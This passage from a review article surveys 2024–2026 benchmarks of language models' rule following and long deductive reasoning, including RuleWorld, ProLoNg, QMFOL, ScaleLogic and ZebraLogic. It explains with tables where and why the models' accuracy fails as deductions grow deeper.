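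Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to record every rule applied and every intermediate value, and counted a record as correct only if it had no errors. The best score on the short programs was 35%, from Gemini. Gemini did no worse with swapped meanings than with ordinary ones, but had difficulty completing a long record without a mistake.

The research institute CosmicAI, some of whose members took part in the study, published a summary in November 2026 titled *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*. It describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only reliable model of the 11 and the problem as largely unsolved. But all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

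Ordinary programming includes a mild version of this problem. Many languages let programmers redefine "+" for their own data types, so a model reading such code has to follow the definition in the file. A model also has to follow the stated definition when legal or office rules give a common word a special meaning.

### Irrelevant rules

In the experiments so far, most or all of the rules were needed. An actual policy manual contains far more rules than any one case requires. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that adding even a few irrelevant rules lowered accuracy. With 12 relevant rules in proof order, PaLM 2-L scored 88%, but it scored about 36% when ten irrelevant rules were added.

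Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, tested newer models with many more rules. Their test, RuleWorld, draws on 4.94 million invented rules such as "If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns." Some questions need a single rule, some combine several independent questions that need up to eight rules in total, and some require a chain of two to four steps. The table gives accuracy when the prompt contains 1,000 rules in ordinary English.

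| Model | Single rule | Several independent questions | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 88.0 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0 | 72.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 64.3 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, still often failed on chains of rules. Every model did worse when it had more rules to choose from. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters averaged 45% across all question types with 100 rules and 30% with 1,000. Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored between 74% and 90% when Yu and colleagues gave them only the rules each question needed. Much of the difficulty is therefore in selecting rules, but these models still got 10% to 26% of answers wrong when they didn't have to.

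One failure shows how a model can miss a rule that is in its prompt. The question is how many "ashen frosts" a big fox has after someone puts it in a celestial garden. Four rules are needed:

- A big fox has 7 ashen frosts.
- Anything in a celestial garden is deeply starving.
- Anything deeply starving drops 3 forbidden voids.
- Each forbidden void lost costs 2 ashen frosts.

The fox therefore loses 3 × 2 = 6 frosts and has 1 left. The model answered 7. It had found the first rule, which mentions both the fox and the frosts, and stopped there. The third rule shares no words with the question, so searching for matching words will not find it. The model first has to derive that the fox is starving, keep track of that fact, and search the list again for rules about starving.

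Other errors in the study are less clearly the model's fault. In one case, a duck "gets" 2 eternal souls, and a rule gives 3 muddy livers to anything that "gains" 1 eternal soul. The model found this rule but decided it did not apply, because "get" is not "gain", and left the duck with its original 10 livers. The answer key has 16. A solver working from the formal version of the rules would give the same answer as the model, since "get" and "gain" are separate symbols there. The key also assumes that effects multiply, so that 2 souls bring 6 livers, though the rule covers only a gain of 1. In another case, a model treated the two verbs as the same but was marked wrong for applying the effect once instead of three times. The prompt does not state either convention, so the scores understate how well the models follow the rules as written.

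Yu and colleagues also built a remedy, DynaRule, which trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to look up rules again at each step. Training keeps almost all of the base model's weights fixed and adds new ones that select which stored rules to attend to. The model is also trained to produce a special search token whenever it needs new rules, which then replace those from the previous step. With 1,000 rules, DynaRule averaged 89.4%, compared with 77.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model in general.

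DynaRule has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on about 111,000 questions from the same generator, from which it could have learned that "get" means "gain". The comparison still suggests that repeated lookup helps. DynaRule's accuracy was 50.2% on 10,000 rules that were not in its training data and 57.0% on 10,000 that were.

### What a changed answer proves

A model that gives different answers to two versions of the same problem may still be able to apply the rule. QwQ 32B could follow definitions in its prompt but could not override the usual meaning of "+", and GPT-5.1 did much better without the irrelevant rules. In such cases, changing the input may be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a method that links the facts and rules in a graph, removes the unneeded ones and puts the rest in a helpful order before the model starts. It improves accuracy, but someone has to redesign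 the preparation for each kind of task.

People are also sensitive to order and belief, and this isn't usually taken to mean that they can't reason. But the effects on models can be much larger. A reordering that barely affects people on simple if-then problems lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by 30 percentage points. A person who has just learned that "+" means "subtract" will make mistakes but will seldom get 93% of the answers wrong.

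Average accuracy can also hide the effect. In the 2026 tests with front-and-behind problems, adding irrelevant statements turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly moved even though more than a quarter of its answers changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the original questions would show how often that happens.

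Identical answers prove little on their own, because a model can make the same mistake on both versions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* therefore uses a stricter score that gives credit only when a model gets both versions right. This score can fall faster than ordinary accuracy as chains grow longer.

A model can answer correctly whatever order the rules come in, even if its internal representations depend on that order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured how differently models represent the same rules in different orders, using problems whose answer does not depend on the order. Successful reasoning was associated with internal activity that still varied with the order.

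## Prompted models: long deductions

Most of the rule puzzles in the tests of wording and order needed a dozen rule applications or fewer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead kept the rules fairly simple and made the deductions longer until the models failed. Their results seem to conflict. In one 2026 test, most reasoning models do little better than guessing beyond depth 10, while in another the best models are almost perfect at depth 20. Much of this conflict comes from comparing the tests by depth, since one problem can require about ninety times as many rule applications as another of the same depth.

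### Prolog programs up to depth 22

Al-Negheimish and colleagues' test, ProLoNg, has 1,200 programs in Prolog, a language whose programs are lists of facts and rules. A typical rule is "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)". The conclusion stands before the ":-", which means "if", and the two conditions after it must both hold. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable question, for a total of 2,400 questions, with 200 at each even depth from 0 to 22.

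The generator keeps rule selection as simple as possible. Only one rule leads to any given conclusion, no rule leads back to itself, and "not" never occurs, so backward chaining never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. The rules and facts are in random order, though, so the model has to find the next one each time. To create the unprovable question, the generator copies all the facts for a different set of objects and alters one of the copied facts so that the proof fails. This is like Mira meeting every condition in a long policy and Omar meeting all but one.

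The researchers ran eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were nearly perfect at shallow depths, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near 50% at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

These problems get harder much faster than their depth increases. At depth 22, the median program has about 2,420 rules and 6,380 facts. The proof needs every rule, but the facts serve two questions, so one proof should use about half of them, or 3,190. The predicate count supports this estimate. Of the 5,604 distinct predicates (symbols such as p and q), rules define about 2,420, and only facts can establish the remaining 3,180 or so. The same calculation gives the figures for the other depths.

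| Depth | Rules in the proof | Facts in the proof (estimate) | Length of the prompt in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 351 |
| 6 | 23 | 33 | 690 |
| 10 | 95 | 134 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 894 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 2,430 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,420 | 3,190 | 62,071 |

The number of rule applications grows 25-fold from depth 10 to depth 22. At depth 22 the model has to establish about 5,600 statements, and the answer depends on every one of them.

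### The drift towards "unprovable"

As the programs grew beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave this answer to the great majority of questions. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. Accuracy therefore fell much faster on provable questions than on unprovable ones. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up when the chain gets too long.

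Ordinary slips would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model works through the proof properly but overlooks one in a thousand of the rules and facts it needs, and answers "unprovable" whenever it can't find one. A single oversight would make it get a provable question wrong, but wouldn't affect its answer to an unprovable one. The model would then get about 79% of the provable questions right at depth 10, 21% at depth 16 and fewer than 1% at depth 22, while getting every unprovable question right. Its overall accuracy would be about 90%, 61% and 50%. This calculation is rough, since it assumes that the model never rechecks its work and that its oversights are independent, but it produces the pattern without assuming that the model behaves differently on larger problems.

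The models' explanations partly fit this account. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the explanations for answers at depth 22 and checked 10% by hand. For GPT-5.5 itself, they had only the summaries that OpenAI provides. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable statement, it typically started the chain correctly but later reported that some fact was missing or had no rule to support it, although the fact was in the program.

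GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements, but only 34 of the summaries named the missing fact. Another 21 listed as missing something that the program did support, 15 were vague or incomplete, and 14 gave an answer with no reasoning. The count of 34 may be too low, because a summary can omit a fact that the full reasoning identified. The 21 wrong explanations are clearer evidence that a correct "unprovable" can come from a mistake. GPT-5.5 must also have made some other kind of error, because overlooking facts can't explain why it failed to reject the other 16 statements.

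DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose full reasoning is open to inspection, did far worse. It rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the unprovable ones, so at this depth its verdicts did not help a user tell the two apart. Only 11% of its correct rejections named the missing fact.

### Separating depth from length

Deeper ProLoNg programs are also longer (the correlation between depth and prompt length is 0.97), so the main results can't show whether depth or length causes the errors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of every even depth about each one, so that a question of depth 0 came with the same long program as a question of depth 10. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models on the original problems and on these shared programs, which had a median length of about 2,600 tokens.

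| Depth of the question | Original problems | Shared programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

A question of depth 0 only requires looking up one fact, yet putting that fact in a longer program lowered the models' scores by almost 14 percentage points. With the program held fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered scores by another 17 points. In a statistical analysis, length and depth had effects of similar size, with the effect of length somewhat larger. The experiment stops at depth 10 and includes a model with only 4 billion parameters, so GPT-5.5 may fail differently at depth 20.

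Accuracy depends on the number of other rules and facts in the prompt, not just the number of tokens. In a separate experiment on different problems, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, added 600 tokens of unrelated filler to each prompt, and the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B barely changed, from 76.7% to 75.7%. When they instead added 20 irrelevant rules that shared some terms with the original rules, for about the same increase in length, its accuracy fell to 50.4%. Models seem to do worse when they have more similar statements to choose among, as in the tests with 1,000 invented rules.

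### High accuracy at depth 20

Zheng and colleagues ran that experiment as part of a larger test with 2,880 problems in English. Each problem gives rules about one kind of thing, such as food items or university students, and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The generator first builds a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules, and this length is the problem's depth. It then adds conditions or alternatives to randomly chosen rules, and the number added, also from 5 to 20, is the width. A rule might then read "if a student has passed the exam and enrolled in the capstone course, the student can graduate or apply for honours". Finally, the generator adds up to 20 irrelevant rules and shuffles everything.

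A language model wrote the English, which was then translated back into logic so that an automated prover could check that the answer had not changed. The researchers also checked 50 problems by hand and found no discrepancies.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.0% of the problems right, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got 97.4%. Both were about as accurate at depth 20 and width 20 as on the easiest problems. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored above 90% overall, but lost 9 and 13 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest combination of depth and width. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's score fell to 60.3%.

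The table compares this test with ProLoNg at the same nominal depth.

| | ProLoNg, depth 20 | QMFOL, depth 20 and width 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Prolog with arbitrary symbols | English about familiar topics |
| What a statement describes | one or two objects, whose order matters | properties of a single thing |
| "Or" and "not" | neither | both |
| Rules that the deduction needs | about 1,820 | 20 |
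| Irrelevant rules | none | 0 to 20 |
| Average or median prompt | about 45,900 tokens | about 1,400 tokens |
| Possible answers | provable, unprovable | true, false, unknown |
| Accuracy by guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Best result | GPT-5.5, 67% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to its overall 99% |

QMFOL has more complicated logic than ProLoNg, since "or" in the conclusions takes it beyond Horn rules. But each deduction is a single chain, so a depth of 20 means 20 rules. ProLoNg's proofs are trees, and at depth 20 they need about ninety times as many rules.

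The results on ProLoNg and QMFOL agree fairly well if we match the tests by number of rules instead of depth. A ProLoNg proof of depth 6 uses 23 rules, and the four open models averaged 89.5% at that depth. One of them, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, is the only model in both studies. It scored 92.2% on QMFOL, but on ProLoNg it was already running out of output tokens at depth 10. The comparison is rough because the tests have different numbers of possible answers and cover different kinds of logic.

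In both tests, models favored the answer that amounts to having found nothing. In QMFOL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 30.0% of the false conclusions "unknown". GPT-5.4 did so for 87.7% without reasoning and 5.7% with high reasoning effort. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models reasoning forward from the premises to the conclusion and seldom trying to prove its opposite. Most of the reasoning models got more than 98% of the true conclusions right, whereas in ProLoNg the provable statements were the difficult ones. A model rarely overlooks a rule when it has 20 to find.

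The familiar topics also let stored knowledge interfere. One mathematics problem includes the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number one less than a power of 2). The premises don't settle this, but DeepSeek V3.2 used its own knowledge that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true". It scored 96.7% on the university problems and 77.9% on the mathematical ones, even though the logical structures were the same. ProLoNg avoids this problem by using meaningless symbols.

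### Training a small model on deeper proofs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, varied the depth of the proofs and the richness of the logic independently. Their generator, ScaleLogic, produces a list of facts and rules with random five-letter words, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", followed by four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. For each of the other three, the generator has removed or reversed one fact or rule that the proof needs. This makes the wrong options hard to spot, so a model has to look for a proof of each candidate.

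The simplest of the five versions of the logic has only single-condition rules, and the others add "and", then "not", then "or", then rules that apply to anyone. ScaleLogic caps the total number of rules at four times the maximum depth, which would be 128 at depth 32. Its problems therefore grow roughly in proportion to their depth, as QMFOL's do, and much more slowly than ProLoNg's.

The researchers tested six existing models on the richest version at every even depth from 4 to 32, with a limit of 65,536 output tokens. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o was close to that score by depth 8 and DeepSeek V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-mini, took longer to decline, but their scores fell markedly beyond depth 12. The largest Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, was still above guessing at depth 32. Small differences between these models mean little because there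 were only 30 problems at each depth, so a score of 40% is 12 right answers where guessing would give seven or eight.

Wang and colleagues then used the problems for training. They took a version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters that does not normally write long reasoning, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. For each maximum depth D, they counted the training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The number of steps followed a power law:

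T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for single-condition rules, 1.67 for rules with "and", and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the training needed in the simplest case and multiplies it by about six in the richest. For rules with "and", gradually raising the depth during training lowered the exponent to 1.33, while training only on the deepest problems raised it to 2.36. The fits cover a limited range of depths and mostly small models, so they may not hold for much deeper problems or much larger models.

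After training, the model could solve problems deeper than any it had trained on, but in the richest logic its accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. The small model still scored 40% at depth 28. Of the six larger models, which had no training on ScaleLogic, only the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 matched it. A model that had learned forward chaining as a general procedure would not fail at a fixed multiple of its training depth.

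The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could have reached correct answers by invalid steps. To check, the researchers trained a model to depth 8 and ran a theorem prover on 1,768 of its correct solutions. Of the roughly 89,000 statements the model made along the way, 94.6% followed from the facts and rules. In 89.4% of the solutions, the earlier statements were enough to establish the final answer. Some of the remaining solutions may also have been valid, because the check did not count arguments that ruled out the other options.

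This experiment also bears on the loss of stored knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on complete correct proofs of the same problems. It scored 97.3% on new ScaleLogic problems, compared with 90.3% after reinforcement learning. But its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require much stored knowledge, fine-tuning cut accuracy from 42.6% to 9.2%. The fine-tuned model may have kept some of the knowledge and merely learned to give short, rigid answers, as is possible for BERT. Rewarding the model at random brought no gain, so the improvement from reinforcement learning came from rewarding correct answers and not just from extra training.

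### Puzzles that require search

A deduction can also get longer because the solver must try possibilities. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 grid puzzles. Each describes a row of two to six houses whose occupants differ in two to six attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. The model has to fill in the whole grid from clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house." With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible grids, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles.

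A large grid isn't necessarily hard, because the clues may settle it one cell at a time. The researchers therefore also ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the times it had to withdraw an assumption that had led to a contradiction. Simple forward chaining is usually enough to solve a puzzle with no conflicts.

Most models from 2024 and early 2025 failed once a logic grid puzzle had more than about 10 million possible grids or 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%. The best model without long reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2% overall and 1% of the largest puzzles. Larger models did little better, and taking the best of 128 attempts did not prevent the decline. Lin and colleagues called this the "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent constraints on the models' reasoning.

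Newer models solve nearly all the ZebraLogic puzzles they are given. In *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 puzzles, GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5%. The constraints that Lin and colleagues saw were therefore not inherent, at least for puzzles of this size.

Zhang, Peng and their co-authors wrote harder puzzles in Chinese by having language models complicate situations that students had described. They used solvers to get the answers. In the hardest set, each puzzle has so many interdependent possibilities that a model can't split it into independent parts. Without tools, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 15.6% of these, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 13.7%.

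On the easier set, where the models could reach many answers by reasoning, listing possibilities was the main source of error. Six of the seven models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they included invalid ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, found something similar when they asked models for every proof of a conclusion that had between 2 and 19 of them. The models tended to settle early on one line of proof, and the share of proofs they found fell as the proofs got deeper. They also often invented an intermediate statement to reach the conclusion. This is the opposite of the ProLoNg error, presumably because the task assumes the conclusion can be proved.

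### Output limits

A model may also fail because it stops writing before it has finished the deduction. This was the main issue in a June 2025 dispute over Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

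Each model was accurate up to some puzzle size, beyond which its accuracy fell to almost zero. Its reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter again near the point of failure, even though the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution procedure. This matters for deduction because a model given the procedure only has to carry out the moves and keep track of the disks.

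Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the tests measured something other than reasoning. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted every failure as an error. In a small trial, several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

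The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the cases it covers, but the output limit explains failures only on the largest towers. Most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to the models deciding to stop early, and one did write, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The trial with short programs does not settle whether the models could list every move correctly. Many textbooks contain such a program, so a model that can write it may still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

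ProLoNg raises the same question on a larger scale. Most of its models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or about 11 for each statement in a proof of depth 22. A line of the program averages about 7 tokens, so just listing the statements would take nearly 40,000 tokens and leave little room for finding or checking them. The two Qwen 3.5 models had a somewhat higher limit of 82,000 tokens, but they often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, as the PITA models did on pigeonhole problems.

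Most of the strongest models never came near the limit. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini all averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. That is at most 13 tokens per statement at depth 16, where GPT-5.5 was still accurate, and fewer than 5 at depth 20, where it was not. At the greater depths, these models can't have written out the whole proof. A model can combine several rule applications without writing each one down, but the theory of direct answers gives little reason to expect this to work for thousands of them.

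Al-Negheimish and colleagues regard the short outputs as a sign that the models use their reasoning budget efficiently, though they add that a higher limit might improve accuracy at the greatest depths. Getting models to keep writing would probably help more when they used less than a third of the limit. *HyperLogic* reports results for one model that support this. On the hardest third of the easier puzzles, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 73,400 reasoning tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. But more writing helps only if the model uses it to make progress. GLM-5.3's wrong answers were slightly longer than its right ones, and in 99 of 585 runs it reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without a usable answer.

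### Models that these tests leave out

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The newest models on ProLoNg date from April 2026, and it has no results for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which *HyperLogic* includes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on QMFOL, has no ProLoNg result, and GPT-5.5, the most accurate on ProLoNg, has no QMFOL result.

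ZebraLogic's history suggests that the exact depth at which models fail will soon be out of date. But progress on ProLoNg may look slow even if models improve quickly, because each extra level adds so many statements. A proof has about 230 statements at depth 10 and about 2,460 at depth 18, so a model that could reliably handle ten times as many statements would gain only about eight levels of depth.

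## Losing track of derived facts in written reasoning

Once a model has written down a derived fact, the fact stays in its context, where every later step can use it. Scores based on final answers don't measure whether later steps actually use it. The common benchmarks also evaluate events in isolation, as *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) points out, so they can't measure whether a model stays consistent across inferences that depend on one another. Researchers have therefore labelled the written steps one by one, altered them to see the effect, or moved the facts into a memory outside the model.

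### Four ways to lose a fact

Suppose a model has to decide whether Mira pays half fare, and then whether she pays a supplement. It can go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Missed fact | "Half fare requires a youth card, and the policy doesn't list one for Mira." The model never applies Rule 1. |
| Unused fact | "Mira holds a youth card." Later: "Nothing here gives Mira a lower fare." The model never connects the card with Rule 2. |
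| Contradicted fact | "Mira holds a youth card." Later: "Since Mira has no card, Rule 2 doesn't apply." |
| Unsupported fact | "Mira pays half fare and travels on a night train, so Mira pays a supplement." Nothing in the problem mentions a night train. |

A missed fact and an unused fact both make a provable statement look unprovable, so the final answer doesn't show which error occurred. When a model misses a fact, the mistake is in rule selection, because there is no derived fact to remember. An unsupported fact usually has the opposite effect and makes an unprovable statement look proved. Overlooking a given fact has the same effect as missing a derived one, as when GPT-5.5 reported that long Prolog programs lacked facts they contained.

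### Rule selection and rule execution

In 2024, Wang and colleagues investigated whether models go wrong in choosing rules or in applying them. They gave GPT-4 problems from CLUTRR, a data set about family relationships. Each problem has facts, such as "Dolores is the sister of Thomas", and rules, such as the rule that the sister of someone's grandson is that person's granddaughter. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering. It applied a single rule well, but its accuracy fell as problems required more rule applications, and fell further when the rules did not appear in the order they were needed.

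Wang and colleagues blame these errors on rule selection. The sixth rule application is no harder to carry out than the first, but by then the model has more facts to search, including those it derived itself, and may have to go back and forth through the list of rules. To test this, they built a system in which a conventional program selects the rules and the language model only applies them.

### A memory outside the model

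The system keeps a fact base, a rule base and a vocabulary of the relations and names in use. It stores each fact in English and in Prolog notation, so the sentence about Dolores also appears as sister_of(Dolores, Thomas). The vocabulary stops the same relation from entering under two names, which would hide a fact from the rules that need it. The system then works in rounds:

1. The language model goes through the problem sentence by sentence and writes every fact and rule into the memory.
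2. A program tries each rule with each combination of facts. It first checks that the relations match and then that each letter stands for the same person throughout. Given Rule 1 of the fare policy, it would refuse to combine Mira the student with Omar who is under 26.
3. The language model receives only a matching rule and its facts, and writes the conclusion in both notations.
4. The conclusion goes into the fact base. In the next round, the program considers only combinations that include a new fact, so it doesn't repeat work.

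The rounds end when a new fact answers the question or the system reaches a limit. If there is still no answer, the model solves the problem with ordinary written reasoning. This is forward chaining in which the program chooses the steps and the model carries them out.

In one example, Harold is Nicole's grandfather and has a daughter called Marie, Nicole is Beverly's daughter, and Beverly is married to Louis. The question is how Marie is related to Louis. The system derives in the first round that Nicole is also Louis's daughter, in the second that Harold is Louis's father, and in the third that Marie is Louis's sister. One rule makes a girl's grandfather the father of each of her parents, so the system also derives that Harold is Beverly's father, which would make the married couple siblings. Both conclusions follow from the given rules, so the system is correct to derive them.

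The table compares the system with plain written reasoning. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Data set | Problems | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, with memory | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 235 | 83.83 | 92.34 | 57.02 | 78.72 |
| ProofWriter (3 to 5 steps) | 300 | 61.33 | 77.33 | 49.67 | 58.00 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 80 | 41.25 | 70.00 | 30.00 | 35.00 |
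| Boxes (objects moved between boxes) | 135 | 91.85 | 100 | 15.60 | 34.29 |

These gains could also come from breaking the task into small pieces, so Wang and colleagues changed who did each step, one step at a time. On CLUTRR, letting GPT-4 choose the rules lowered accuracy from 92.34% to 82.98%, slightly below plain written reasoning. Letting a program draw the conclusions lowered it only to 90.64%. These results fit well with their explanation that rule selection was the problem.

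The results on ProofWriter were the reverse. On its five-step problems, the full system scored 74.67%, and it still scored 73.33% when GPT-4 chose the rules. Accuracy fell to 52.00%, about the same as plain reasoning, when a program drew the conclusions. The researchers note that each ProofWriter problem involves a single object, which makes choosing rules easier, and that a strict program handles loosely worded rules poorly. Choosing rules was therefore the weak point in problems with several people, but much less so in these single-object problems.

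The order of the rules also mattered less than the first experiment suggests. On CLUTRR problems with five or six steps, plain reasoning scored 66% with the rules in order, 64% with the rules shuffled, and 58% when two irrelevant rules were added as well. The memory system scored between 74% and 76% in all three cases.

The memory was also incomplete. The model used it to answer only 69% of the CLUTRR problems and 67% of the ProofWriter problems, and fell back on ordinary reasoning for the rest. Facts were often missing from the start when a sentence contained several facts or used a pronoun, or when the problem described one relation in two ways.

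Many AI agents now use external memories, and some of these lose facts too. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems that store parts of past conversations for later use. A system can lose a fact when summarising, storing or retrieving it, and the model can misuse even a fact that is retrieved correctly. In one test, Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. If the summary drops that condition, the model will wrongly expect a map after he has been meditating. The same kind of summary would turn Rule 1 into "students hold a youth card". Retrieving more entries or using a stronger language model helped little, and in several cases made the results worse.

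### Unsupported steps in long reasoning

The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments wrote fairly short reasoning, whereas reasoning models write hundreds of sentences, with false starts and checks. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,718 such texts by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They included 2,880 attempts at ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, 3,966 at the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and 4,872 at PlanBench, in which the model plans a sequence of actions, such as restacking blocks.

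A second language model labelled each step, usually a sentence, with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking a result or rejecting it. A conventional program then went through the labels in order and built a tree of what the first model had established, with a branch for each assumption. At any step, the program could check whether a new result followed from the earlier ones and whether the current branch could still lead to a correct solution.

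In one ZebraLogic puzzle, Qwen split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped Case 2, which could still have worked. Steps 87 and 88 rederived the result of step 68 in different words, and step 90 contradicted the assumption that defined Case 1. Qwen did not detect that Case 1 had failed until step 112.

Li and colleagues count several kinds of unsupported deduction. In the most common kind, which occurred about once every 100 steps, the model derives a result that the facts established so far do not permit. The table gives percentages for this kind, and its last row gives the percentage of correct branches that the model wrongly rejected.

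| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one unsupported result | 60 | 56 | 96 |
| Unsupported results the model never checked | 59.1 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| Unsupported results caught by the first later check | 4.7 | 24.1 | 30.8 |
| Unsupported results approved by that check | 36.2 | 31.7 | 29.1 |
| Wrong final answers that depended on one | 35 | 65 | 79 |
| Correct final answers that depended on one | 15 | 1 | 13 |
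| Wrongly rejected branches the model returned to | 21 | 18 | 1.5 |

Checking therefore caught fewer than a third of the errors on every task. On ZebraLogic, the model approved 89% of the unsupported results it checked. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a separate large-scale analysis in which reasoning models devoted much of their text to confirming results, seldom caught errors that way, and used 20.3% fewer tokens when researchers suppressed the checks.

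When the model wrongly rejected a branch, it spent a median of 37.5% of its text away from that branch. But texts with such a rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer, presumably because the model often found another route to the right answer.

In some failures, the model didn't use a solution it had already found. Of the texts that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens, 17.7% contained a complete correct solution, rising to 30.8% on the 24 Game. The model also often derived a result it already had, typically from 29 to 70 steps earlier, depending on the task. This did little harm because the repeated steps took up only about 1% of the tokens.

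The labels are imperfect. Four researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed 27 of 34 unsupported results, but only about a third of the cases labeled as abandoning a promising line. A model trained to score individual steps did far worse, and only 4 of the 43 steps it flagged were confirmed. This would be expected if most of these errors are visible only when a step is compared with earlier ones. For example, "Mira pays full fare" looks wrong only to a reader who remembers the youth card.

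The study covers only the Qwen 3 family, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Unsupported results became rarer as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but not from 8 to 32 billion. Newer and much larger models may behave differently.

Models also miss contradictions in the premises. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on long chains of premises, some of them inconsistent. The five smaller models without reasoning training detected no contradictions, whether they came early or late. The reasoning models did better, but none reached the study's 95% threshold, even though some could follow long consistent chains.

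### Which claims support the answer

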